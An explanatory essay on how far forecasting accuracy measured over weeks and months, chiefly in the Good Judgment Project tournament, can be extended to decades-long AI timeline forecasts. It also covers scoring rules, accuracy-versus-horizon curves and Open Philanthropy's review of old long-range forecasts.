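# Extrapolating short-horizon forecasting skill to decades-long AI forecasts

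## What does it mean to extend short-range forecasting skill to decades?

A judgmental forecast comes from a person's judgment rather than a statistical model. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists have collected such forecasts as probabilities and scored them once the outcomes were known. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and learning the outcome. Most of this research uses horizons of weeks or months, sometimes a few years. AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, have often looked 10 to 30 years ahead, and almost nobody has scored probability forecasts over horizons that long. Anyone who uses the scored record to decide how far to trust an AI timeline is therefore extrapolating from short horizons to much longer ones.

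The best-known part of that record comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by University of Pennsylvania psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The project won every year, and its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). After each year, the team named the most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters.

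A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Over all four years, the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The grantmaker Open Philanthropy said most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months, and judged that such forecasts reveal little about long-range forecasting, meaning forecasting at least ten years ahead.

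In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The superforecasters' date was 21 years away, about a hundred times the 76 days above. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's superforecasters had earned that title on geopolitical questions, most of them in the earlier tournaments and the rest on Good Judgment Open, an online successor.

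### Scoring a probability

Nobody can mark a single 90% forecast right or wrong, so researchers score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score. They count each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the gap between that number and the stated probability, and average the squares over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not, so one miss adds as much to the total as 81 hits at the same probability.

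Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%. If they say 90% instead, their expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if they had said 50%.

Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable because they can be on different scales. The tournament's own rule adds the squared gaps for the event and for its opposite, which doubles every score, so Mellers and colleagues give 0.02 and 1.62 for the two 90% forecasts above. Halving a score on this 0-to-2 scale converts it to the 0-to-1 scale. The team itself has mixed up the two. In its 2019 chapter, it wrote out the two-part sum for a 60% forecast that came true, which equals 0.32, but printed the result as 0.16.

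An AI timeline can be scored the same way, one date at a time. The panel's median expert gave a 25% chance of general intelligence by 2039, again assuming it comes before 2100. That forecast will score 0.06 if 2039 passes without it and 0.56 if it has arrived. The forecast of 50% by 2050 will score 0.25 either way. The median year is the number people quote, but it is the only point on the timeline where the Brier score doesn't depend on the outcome.

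A good Brier score takes two abilities, one of which is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of a hundred events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about seventy happen. The volunteers in the tournament were mostly well calibrated, but they were overconfident when they said they were certain. Their forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth.

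The other ability is discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination at all. Suppose 100 countries have border disputes, and the borders of ten of them change over the next 20 years. The base rate, meaning how often a given kind of event happens in a given period, is 10% per 20 years. Someone who answers 10% for every country is perfectly calibrated but gives Sudan and Canada the same probability.

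Now take a forecaster, Dana, who does know something. Dana gives 20 of the countries a 60% chance of a border change and the other 80 a 20% chance. Borders change in six of the first group and four of the second. The AUC measures discrimination as the chance that a forecaster rated a random event that happened above a random one that did not, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across all pairs of one country whose borders changed and one whose borders did not, Dana rated the changed country higher in 51% and rated the two equally in 43%, which gives an AUC of 0.72.

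AUC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked. If Dana had said 30% and 5% instead of 60% and 20%, the AUC would still be 0.72. Open Philanthropy describes AUC, "roughly speaking", as how often forecasters were above 50% on the outcome that turned out to be correct. That description can mislead for rare events. With the lower numbers, Dana never goes above 50% on any border change, even though the ranking is just as good.

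### What "chance" means

People who worry about long horizons often say that accuracy falls to chance. Chance compared with what? At least three simple rules go by that name, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use all of them as baselines:

- answer 50% every time, which scores 0.25 regardless of what happens;
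- predict no change, which means answering 0% every time;
- answer the base rate every time.

A skill score expresses this comparison as the share of a baseline's error that the forecaster removes. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. A score of 0 means the forecaster matched the baseline, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse. The example below returns to the 100 countries.

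| Rule or forecaster | Brier score | AUC | Skill score against 50% | Skill score against base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every country | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.78 |
| 0% for every country | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| 10% for every country | 0.090 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Dana, saying 60% and 20% | 0.116 | 0.72 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Dana, saying 30% and 5% | 0.080 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

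Dana's original forecasts have less than half the error of the 50% rule, but more error than the base rate or a forecast that nothing will ever change. Whether Dana is far better than chance or worse than chance therefore depends on which baseline is used to represent chance.

Splitting the Brier score into parts shows what went wrong for Dana. Tetlock and colleagues write the score as calibration error plus uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), so forecasters can't change it. Resolution is the credit for sorting countries into groups whose real frequencies differ from the base rate. Dana's groups changed borders at rates of 30% and 5%, which gives a resolution of 0.010. But Dana had forecast 60% and 20% for those groups, which gives a calibration error of 0.036, more than three times the resolution. A forecaster like Dana, who can identify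 the riskier countries but badly overstates the risk, looks skilled on AUC and unskilled on the Brier score.

The base rate is harder for the human forecaster to beat than it sounds, because the 10% in the table comes from counting the border changes afterwards. Nobody had that number at the start, so Tetlock and colleagues call beating it "a nontrivial achievement". Someone who guessed at the start that the base rate was 20%, and answered 20% every time, would score 0.10, no better than someone who predicted no change.

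Friedman and colleagues report average tournament scores, on the 0-to-1 scale, of 0.189 for untrained people working alone and 0.093 for superforecasters. Both are better than 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% on every question. These averages alone don't show whether either group beat a base-rate rule, because that rule's score depends on how many of the events happened.

Baseline scores also change with the forecast horizon. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year. Over one year, a forecaster who always gives the base rate gets a Brier score of about 0.02. Over 20 years the risk compounds to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and the same forecaster, with the same knowledge, scores about 0.22. A plot of raw Brier scores against horizon would therefore show accuracy falling steeply without any loss of skill. For rare events whose risk accumulates over time, it is fairer to plot a skill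 score measured against the base rate for the same period.

### Better than a baseline, or better than other people?

"Forecasting skill extends to 20 years" can mean that forecasts at 20 years still beat some stated baseline, which is a claim about absolute accuracy. It can also be a claim about relative skill, which is how much better one forecaster or group is than another on the same questions. In that sense, it means that those who are better at one year are still better at 20. The two claims are easily confused, and evidence for one need not support the other.

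The tournament evidence on relative skill is strong within the range tested. If the first year's top forecasters had only been lucky, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 people across 199 events and called forecasting skill "surprisingly consistent over time".

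People who did well on one year's short-range questions also did well on the next year's. Their skill persisted over calendar time, but the forecasting horizon never grew, so these results don't show whether they can forecast decades ahead.

The main comparisons also use scores that the team standardised within each question, because volunteers chose which questions to answer and some chose easier ones. Standardising was the right choice, but the resulting scores show only how well people forecast relative to each other.

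Part of the superforecasters' edge came from conditions that a one-off forecast about 2047 does not reproduce. The researchers put them in elite groups, and they made 7.8 predictions per question, while the average participant made fewer than two. But constant updating can't fully explain their edge, because they were already ahead before most of the news had come in. On second-year questions that ran for at least a month, superforecasters scored about 0.13 in the opening week on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, while the other groups scored between 0.19 and 0.23. These data can't show how much of such a lead survives a horizon of decades.

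Long-range forecasts can be accurate even when specialists are no better at making them than non-specialists. When Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts of border changes up to 25 years ahead, both groups beat the base rate, and the specialists had no significant edge.

A forecaster can also do better than others and still lose to the base rate, as Dana does. Her score of 0.116 is much better than that of somebody who answers 50% for everything, but both are worse than the base rate's. Relative skill can remain even when discrimination is gone. Suppose the horizon is so long that nobody can tell one country from another, and every forecaster's AUC is 0.5. Someone who says 10% for every country scores 0.09, and someone who says 30% scores 0.13. That gap reflects real skill, which consists of knowing how little one knows. If superforecasters keep an advantage over decades, it could well be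 of this kind. Their timelines would then be less overconfident than other people's without being informative about the date.

If only the claim about relative skill holds, a reader of the 2026 panel should prefer the superforecasters' answer to the experts' but has no assurance that either beats a simple baseline. The two medians are only three years apart, so the choice between them makes little difference on this question. It matters far more whether anyone's forecast at that distance is better than the baseline.

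## What do tournament accuracy curves imply when they are extended?

An accuracy curve plots forecasting accuracy against horizon. The Good Judgment Project included one in an unpublished report to its sponsor on the tournament's fourth year, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reproduced it in a footnote to his 2019 post on long-range forecasting. It plots accuracy, measured by AUC, against the number of days left before a question closed, with separate lines for superforecasters and regular forecasters. It covers yes-or-no questions from the second, third and fourth years, excluding conditional ones.

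Just before questions closed, regular forecasters and superforecasters were both almost always on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before closing, regular forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser says nobody can know how fast the superforecasters' accuracy would have fallen on much longer questions, but that extending the results is "at least compatible with" it falling "fairly slowly".

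That weak wording is appropriate, because few questions lasted long enough to provide data for the far end of the curve. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) gives the durations of 166 yes-or-no questions from the tournament's first two years. The median was 72 days, and three-quarters of the questions ran for about 145 days or less. If the later years were similar, the superforecasters' results at 125 and 375 days come from largely different sets of questions. The curve could be flat between those points because the superforecasters could predict almost as well eight months further ahead, or because the few questions open for more than a year happened to be easier for them.

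Tetlock has described the same gap as a difference in how far ahead people can see, though his numbers vary. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead (quoted in Kokotajlo (2019), *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said superforecasters were about as accurate at 400 days as regular forecasters were at about 80. A slide in Tetlock (2016), *How Much Better Can We Get*, equates the accuracy of superforecaster teams at 400 days with that of regular forecasters at 150.

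Each of these pairs matches the two groups at a single level of accuracy, and nobody has shown that the ratio between their horizons stays the same at other levels. If it did, and regular forecasters reached chance at 375 days, a ratio of 400/150 would mean that superforecasters reach chance at 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. With a ratio of 400/80, they would get there at 1,875 days, a little over five years. Under either ratio, their accuracy would fall to chance in years rather than decades. Tetlock pointed out that the tournament hadn't asked about horizons much beyond 400 days, and that in his earlier tournaments people found it very hard to do much better than chance at five years.

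### Fitting a half-life

John Maxwell suggested a more systematic approach in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. A reader copied the comment into a LessWrong discussion, *How feasible is long range forecasting*. Researchers would ask people to forecast over several short horizons, fit a curve to their accuracy or otherwise estimate the "half-life" of the knowledge behind the forecasts, and extend the result to long horizons. Maxwell offered this as a question and didn't specify a curve, though the choice of curve matters more than anything else.

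A half-life needs a quantity that can fall to zero, and AUC bottoms out at 0.5. So define skill as 2 × (AUC − 0.5), which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect ranking. (This is a rescaled AUC, unlike the skill score, which compares Brier scores.) Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of forecasters has an AUC of 0.85 at 4 months and 0.80 at 12 months. Their skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Three ordinary curves pass exactly through both points:

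- A straight line loses 0.10 of skill every eight months. The remaining 0.60 lasts another 48 months, so the forecasters reach chance at year 5.
- An exponential loses the same fraction of skill, here a seventh, every eight months. Its half-life is 3 years.
- A power law loses the same fraction each time the horizon grows by the same factor, here a seventh for every tripling. With the horizon *t* in years, skill is 0.60 × *t*^(−0.14).

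| Horizon | AUC, straight line | AUC, exponential | AUC, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 12 months | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 years | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 5 years | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 25 years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

(The table holds the straight line at chance after year 5, because continuing it would give an AUC of −1 at 25 years, which is impossible.)

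If the power law holds, these forecasters can rank events 25 years ahead almost as well as Dana ranked the 100 countries. If either of the other two curves holds, they have no skill left by then. All three curves fit the same two measurements perfectly. Other curves are also candidates, including a log-logistic curve that researchers have projected out to 100 years.

A third measurement between the first two would hardly help distinguish the three curves. At 8 months, the straight line gives 0.825, the exponential 0.824 and the power law 0.818. If researchers measured AUC on 500 questions, half of which resolved yes, the standard error would be about 0.02, almost three times the largest gap between the curves. A measurement at two years would help more, because the power law is then 0.03 to 0.05 above the other two.

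Measurement error is a serious problem even if we are sure the curve is exponential. If the true AUC at 12 months is 0.84 rather than 0.80, a difference of two standard errors, the half-life is about 16 years instead of 3, and the AUC at 25 years is 0.62. If the true AUC at 12 months is 0.76, the half-life is only about 19 months. These standard errors are for 500 questions. With 20 questions that stay open for a year, the standard error is about 0.10, which is too large to rule out even that skill rises with horizon.

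Enough data would shrink these errors but still wouldn't show where the decline stops. A forecaster's skill might come from both following the news closely and having a sense of which countries are chronically unstable. The advantage from following the news could fade within a couple of years, while the other barely fades. Suppose the lasting part contributes 0.40 of skill and the fading part contributes 0.30 at 4 months and 0.20 at 12. Total skill again falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the AUC at 8 months is 0.82, as before. The fading part has a half-life of only about 14 months, much shorter than the 3 years in the first example. Yet the AUC levels off at 0.70 and remains at that level at 25 years.

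The part of forecasting accuracy that seems to last may eventually disappear too. Knowing which countries are chronically unstable might help for ten years and then stop helping after a war changes the region. No one could tell this from the first year's forecasts.

### Days before closing are not years ahead

A bigger tournament of the same kind would fix the statistical problems within the first year or two, but a deeper problem would remain. These curves measure how accuracy changes as a question approaches its end, and much of that change comes from news about the answer.

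One of the tournament's questions asked whether the Nikkei 225, a Japanese share index, would close at or above 9,500 on 30 September 2011. It closed around 8,700. Someone forecasting on the last afternoon needed little more than the current price. Satopää and colleagues expected the crowd's beliefs to drift towards certainty because every question would resolve within a set period, and their statistical model of those beliefs allowed for this drift.

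The same pattern appears when machines make the forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares language models with prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events, and groups the forecasts by time left before resolution, down to the final three hours. Accuracy generally improved as resolution approached. Some models beat the market at longer horizons, but the market absorbed breaking news faster and was more accurate near the end. Such a curve therefore partly reflects how quickly forecasters absorb news. To limit this effect, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of combining human and machine forecasts, uses only forecasts made at least seven days before resolution.

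Averages over a whole question have the same weakness. Mellers and colleagues found that participants were on the right side of 50% on 75% of the days they had a forecast in place, clearly better than the 47% for guessing. But that average combines the last days of a question with the first.

Accuracy can even rise when nobody learns anything about the future. A commenter in *How feasible is long range forecasting* uses the example of earthquakes that are equally likely every day. If the chance is 0.19% a day, a region has a 50% chance of at least one earthquake in a year. Suppose forecasters are asked whether each of many identical regions will have an earthquake that year. On the first day they know only the daily rate, so they say 50% for every region, and their AUC is 0.5. With 30 days to go, about 47% of the regions have already had an earthquake. They now say 100% for those regions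 and 5.5% for the rest, which raises their AUC to 0.97, even though they are no better at predicting the next day's earthquakes than they were at the start.

In the tournament, unlike in this example, a question closed as soon as the event happened. For instance, a question about a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China opened in February 2012 and was due to run until 30 December, but an outbreak in May would have closed it then. Early closing removes most of the easy forecasts about things that have already happened, but it creates a new distortion if the curve plots accuracy by days before the question actually closed.

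To see why, suppose two of the earthquake regions each have a 300-day question. The first has an earthquake on day 200, which closes its question, and the second has none. One hundred days before closing, the first question is on day 100 with 200 days left to run, and the second is on day 200 with 100 days left. A forecaster who knows only the daily rate gives 32% for the first region and 17% for the second. This ranking is correct and earns credit for discrimination, but it comes entirely from counting days back from closing. It is unclear from Muehlhauser's description whether the project's curve has this flaw, or how large the effect would be among questions as varied as the tournament's.

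Long-range questions also depend on different causes than short-range ones. In November 2011 the tournament asked whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria through 31 January 2012. Knowing whether the army was holding together that month helped answer this. Assad remained president past that date and lost power in December 2024. A forecaster looking 20 years ahead in 2011 would have needed a view on his foreign backers, the economy and how long his opponents could hold out, and most of that winter's news would have helped little.

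Slow causes may be easier or harder to forecast than fast ones. Kokotajlo warns against applying the tournament's horizons to other subjects, since information about the weather is out of date within days while information about the climate stays useful for decades. How steeply accuracy falls with horizon on news-driven questions is therefore weak evidence about whether people can forecast slow trends.

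### The choice of questions

A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the tournament's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. That makes sense for a competition, because obvious questions don't separate good forecasters from bad ones, but it lowers accuracy at the curve's longest horizons. A question that lasts 418 days, the longest in the data from the first two years, is 43 days old when it has 375 days left. Forecasts made that far ahead are therefore about questions recently chosen for being uncertain, and they don't show how predictable world events in general are a year ahead.

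A question's wording can have an equally large effect. Another commenter in *How feasible is long range forecasting* imagines a coin weighted to land heads 80% of the time. Even the best forecaster can't usefully predict whether a run of flips will come out above 80% heads, but can estimate the share of heads very well. Many forecasting questions resemble the one about exceeding 80%, because their writers set the threshold near the current best guess.

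TedSanders, who spent years trading in prediction markets, argued in the same discussion that accuracy curves depend on the questions asked. Questions about whether the Sun will exist in ten years would give a high, flat curve, and questions about coin flips would give a low, flat one. On this view, the slope of the tournament's curve mostly reflects its questions, and if they concern uncertain political events in the near term, the slope shows how fast information came in. This view is slightly overstated, since superforecasters and regular forecasters had different curves in the same tournament, but it is a good reason not to treat the slope as a fixed property of human foresight.

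niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* found that, on the public forecasting sites PredictionBook and Metaculus, forecasts on the same question generally improved as its resolution approached, but questions with longer horizons did not get worse forecasts than questions with shorter ones. One plausible explanation is that people who wrote questions that resolved several years ahead tended to pick easier ones.

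This makes "20-year accuracy" hard to define. Forecasters would probably do well on questions about which of today's democracies will still hold elections in 20 years, and badly on questions about which party will win them. A curve fitted to one-year questions couldn't show which of these results applies to a particular forecast.

### What the first year supports

The curve does limit how fast superforecasters can have lost skill within the first year, at least on the tournament's kind of question. In the invented example, the AUC is 0.85 at 4 months. If skill had a half-life of 4 months, it would halve twice by month 12 and the AUC would drop to 0.59. The superforecasters' actual results at 125 and 375 days were about equal, so a decline that fast looks very unlikely, even though few questions were open for a year. A half-life of one year would lower the AUC only to 0.72, which is much harder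 to rule out with so few long questions.

For regular forecasters, the same curve suggests that foresight fades quickly. A year before questions closed, they had almost none of the ability to rank events correctly that they showed near closing. Extending the superforecasters' line may suggest a slow decline, but that line describes only the top 2% of volunteers.

The evidence for ranking forecasters is stronger than the evidence about the slope of the accuracy curve. News and the organiser's choice of uncertain questions affect every forecaster, so these distortions largely cancel when two groups answer the same questions at the same time. Mellers and colleagues split the questions into short, medium and long ones, scored each person on each set, and found that people who did well on one set tended to do well on the others. A single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation in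 scores. The long questions lasted 418 days at most, so the result supports choosing forecasters by their short-range record only for questions up to about a year ahead.

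## What did Open Philanthropy find when it looked for long-range track records?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026), funds some causes that may take decades to produce results. Its staff read forecasts of how a field will develop when they choose what to fund, and they wanted to know which ones to trust. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) also linked the inquiry to "hits-based giving", which means funding projects that will probably fail, because the few successes could be very large.

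Most arguments Muehlhauser had seen about whether long-range forecasting works relied on anecdotes, with optimists citing old forecasts that look prescient and skeptics citing embarrassing ones. The best remedy would be a series of experiments with many long-range questions, but each would take at least ten years to produce a result, so he looked at forecasts that people had already made.

Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser first looked for studies that had checked large collections of old forecasts, and found a few, all with serious limitations. He then gathered old forecasting exercises to score himself, but soon decided that the results wouldn't be worth the effort. Finally, he commissioned a follow-up study on horizons of ten years or more from the researchers who had done one of the studies he had found, an analysis of technology forecasts with unusually transparent methods. The follow-up,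 Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, also settled little. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, published in October 2019, Muehlhauser mainly concluded that the old exercises teach us little, and gave seven reasons.

### Seven obstacles

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Another forecast from the same source was that automation would reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough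 to score. It was wrong, since the concentration that year was about 370.

Forecasters can get around vague wording by naming judges in advance and forecasting their verdict. A Metaculus question did this for a disputed kind of nuclear reaction. Two named people would decide whether the evidence was convincing by the end of 2018, and three physicists would settle any disagreement. But such a forecast is partly about the judges, and Muehlhauser thinks the method often takes too many resources.

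Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. In 1967 someone forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the true figure, but the sources differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over. Other forecasts concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer exist, or used gross national product, which was no longer a common measure when the forecasts were checked.

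Forecasters had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises went back to score them, and few exercises had several people or methods forecasting the same questions. Where one method did beat another, the studies were rarely randomised trials, so they couldn't show why.

He also doubted that other people's results would carry over to his colleagues. Grant investigators write their questions in a hurry, often about things with no clear base rate, while the researchers who run tournaments word theirs very carefully. That might make the investigators less accurate. But many of them have had hours of calibration training, and some of their grants depend on stable long-run trends, which may be easier to forecast than elections.

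The remaining obstacles are the most serious. Old forecasts rarely came with probabilities or any baseline to compare them with. A researcher can discard the vague and uncheckable forecasts and still have hundreds left, but almost none of those include a probability.

Suppose half of an author's forecasts came true. If the author was 90% sure of each one, the Brier score is 0.41, which is terrible. If the author was 50% sure, the score is 0.25 and the calibration is perfect. Words such as "likely" don't show how sure the author was, because people use them for very different probabilities. Tetlock and Gardner describe a military report to President Kennedy that gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance". Its author later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy seems to have read the phrase as encouragement.

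A hit rate of 50% also means little without a baseline. It would be poor if simply extending the existing trend would have been right 80% of the time, and impressive if each predicted event had only a one-in-fifty chance of happening. Tetlock's tournaments gave each question a fixed set of answers, so he knew how often random guessing would be right. Old long-range forecasting exercises seldom did that. Where past data survive, researchers can still check how well extending the trend would have done. For other subjects, Muehlhauser suggests comparing the forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same period, but nobody can conduct that poll now.

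### What went wrong with the commissioned study

Carie Mullins worked at Bryce Space and Technology, a consultancy that had done the earlier study for the US Defense Department. Muehlhauser picked 17 documents for the new study, and Mullins dropped one because it only repeated other people's forecasts. The rest included *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (1990). Muehlhauser preferred authors who had put real effort into their forecasts, sounded aware of how hard the task was and wrote for demanding readers such as governments. If anything, that choice should have made long-range forecasting look more accurate than it usually is.

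The team extracted 769 forecasts, judged 761 clear enough to assess, and could establish what had happened for 435. For a forecast that named a single year, Mullins counted a success if the event came before or after that year by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. The 1972 forecast about carbon dioxide looked 28 years ahead, so this rule would allow any date from about 1992 to 2008. The concentration reached 380 parts per million around 2005, so the forecast would count as a success even though its date of 2000 was wrong.

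By this standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, and concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing and that forecasts in one range of horizons were no more accurate than those in another.

Muehlhauser found problems in the results that he hadn't foreseen, and described them in the notes that Open Philanthropy published with his post. The study treats each forecast as a claim that something will *first* happen in about a certain year. Many of the forecasts weren't claims of that kind:

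- A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space ground stations would have in 1985. The description already fitted in 1972, so Mullins marked the forecast wrong, with an error of 13 years.
- A 1978 forecast put 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 in work in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. But the share had reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and the rule allowed only 3.6 years.
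- Another forecast held that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. That isn't a claim about when something will happen, and neither is a forecast that world population in 2000 would be below seven billion. Many forecasts like these received a timing error of zero.

The first-occurrence rule therefore made some good forecasts look like failures, and a comparison with randomly guessed dates wrongly included some forecasts of no change. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Before running the statistical tests, Mullins removed 12 forecasts with errors of more than 23 years, all of them failures. In five of the 12, the event is recorded as happening before the forecast was made. One of these, written in 1980 about farmland in 2000, is recorded as coming true in 1969.

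The study also discarded what little the forecasters had said about their confidence. Mullins treated "likely", "probably" and any stated probability of 60% or more as "will happen", and excluded statements with "may" or "could" as not being forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who wrote "likely" to mean 65% would be marked wrong 35% of the time.

The claim that every method beat guessing comes from a misread test. Mullins tested the hypothesis that each method was at least as good as guessing, failed to reject it, and concluded that the method was better. Forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing, but Mullins still counted them as better. In an appendix, the same test with slightly different counts (nine successes in 61) gives a p-value of 0.04, which would make the experts significantly worse than guessing by the usual threshold.

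The poor result for expert opinion matters here because expert opinion is the closest thing in the study to judgmental forecasting. But it is weak evidence, because all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by RAND, an American research institute. That report is also the source of the "reliable weather forecasts" and the "high-IQ machines". The study found that extrapolating trends beat asking experts, but it can't show how much of the difference was due to the report's vague wording.

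The success rate barely changes with the forecast horizon, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that short-range skill extends to decades, because the window for success grows with the horizon. The window is 7 years for a 10-year forecast and 16 years for a 25-year forecast, so guesses also succeed more often at longer range. Mullins's appendix gives the chance of a lucky guess for each forecast length, but the main comparison uses only the 21% average.

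| Horizon | Forecasts checked | Success rate | Success rate of a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 17% (at 15 years) |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% | 27% (at 25 years) |

On these figures, the 10-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as guesses, while the longest-range forecasts succeeded only about a third more often. Skill can therefore decline even when the success rate stays flat. But these figures are weak evidence that it did, because the guessing rates are doubtful too. They assume that an event is equally likely in every year of a 59-year span. Mullins got that length by adding the longest horizon in the data to the largest error left after outliers were removed. Muehlhauser doesn't find this model of guessing convincing.

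Open Philanthropy advised readers not to draw major conclusions from the study. It suggested that the collection might still be useful to someone who scored the forecasts differently. A different scoring method would remove the first-occurrence problem, but it couldn't supply the probabilities that the forecasters never wrote down.

### Is the question badly posed?

Some LessWrong readers objected to Muehlhauser's title. One was puzzled that people keep asking whether long-range forecasting is feasible as though there were a single answer. The answer is trivially yes for some questions and trivially no for others, as TedSanders's examples of the Sun and coin flips show. This commenter said the sensible way to test whether long-range forecasting is possible at all is to give the best superforecaster the easiest questions. Another reader agreed that predictability varies but thought it defeatist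 to stop there, since researchers could sort subjects by how predictable they are.

The objection applies to the title but not to most of the search. Muehlhauser looked for source documents that forecast something at least somewhat different from the present, which ruled out claims such as that vacuum cleaners will continue to exist. He also set aside studies confined to a handful of economic or environmental indicators, because a grantmaker has to forecast whatever its grants depend on, whether or not convenient data exist. For that purpose, it makes sense to ask how well people have forecast a varied set of consequential questions. Vague wording and missing probabilities make their record hard to judge, however narrow the set of questions.

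The commenters have a point about averages. In Mullins's data, 41% of the forecasts about demographics succeeded, but only 18% of those about the economy did. The overall success rate of 35% therefore depends on how many forecasts of each kind the 16 documents contained. Even a flawless version of the study would have measured the success rate for that mixture, whereas a funder betting on population trends would need the rate for demographic forecasts. Muehlhauser partly concedes this when he worries about whether any study's questions resemble those his colleagues ask.

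One of the LessWrong readers concluded that if Open Philanthropy mainly wants to know whether its staff are good at the forecasts they actually make, it should check whether they stay well calibrated at long horizons. By 2019 the staff had been recording forecasts for several years.

### The funder's own forecasts

When Open Philanthropy's grant investigators recommend a grant, they can add predictions with probabilities and dates to the write-up. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another gave an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew the grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers the 2,850 predictions that staff had made by 16 March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score. Staff had marked 382 as true and 361 as false, and had set aside 115 as too vague, too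 laborious to check or no longer applicable. The remaining 487 were overdue, mostly because investigators tend to score old predictions only when a grant comes up for renewal.

The 743 scored predictions were fairly well calibrated:

| Stated probability | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
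| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 63% |

The clear exception is the last row, where staff were nearly certain and only five of eight predictions came true. Eight is a very small sample, but the row with the lowest probabilities also suggests overconfidence, since predictions there averaged 6% and came true 11% of the time. Prieto advised the typical colleague to be less bold when something feels almost certain.

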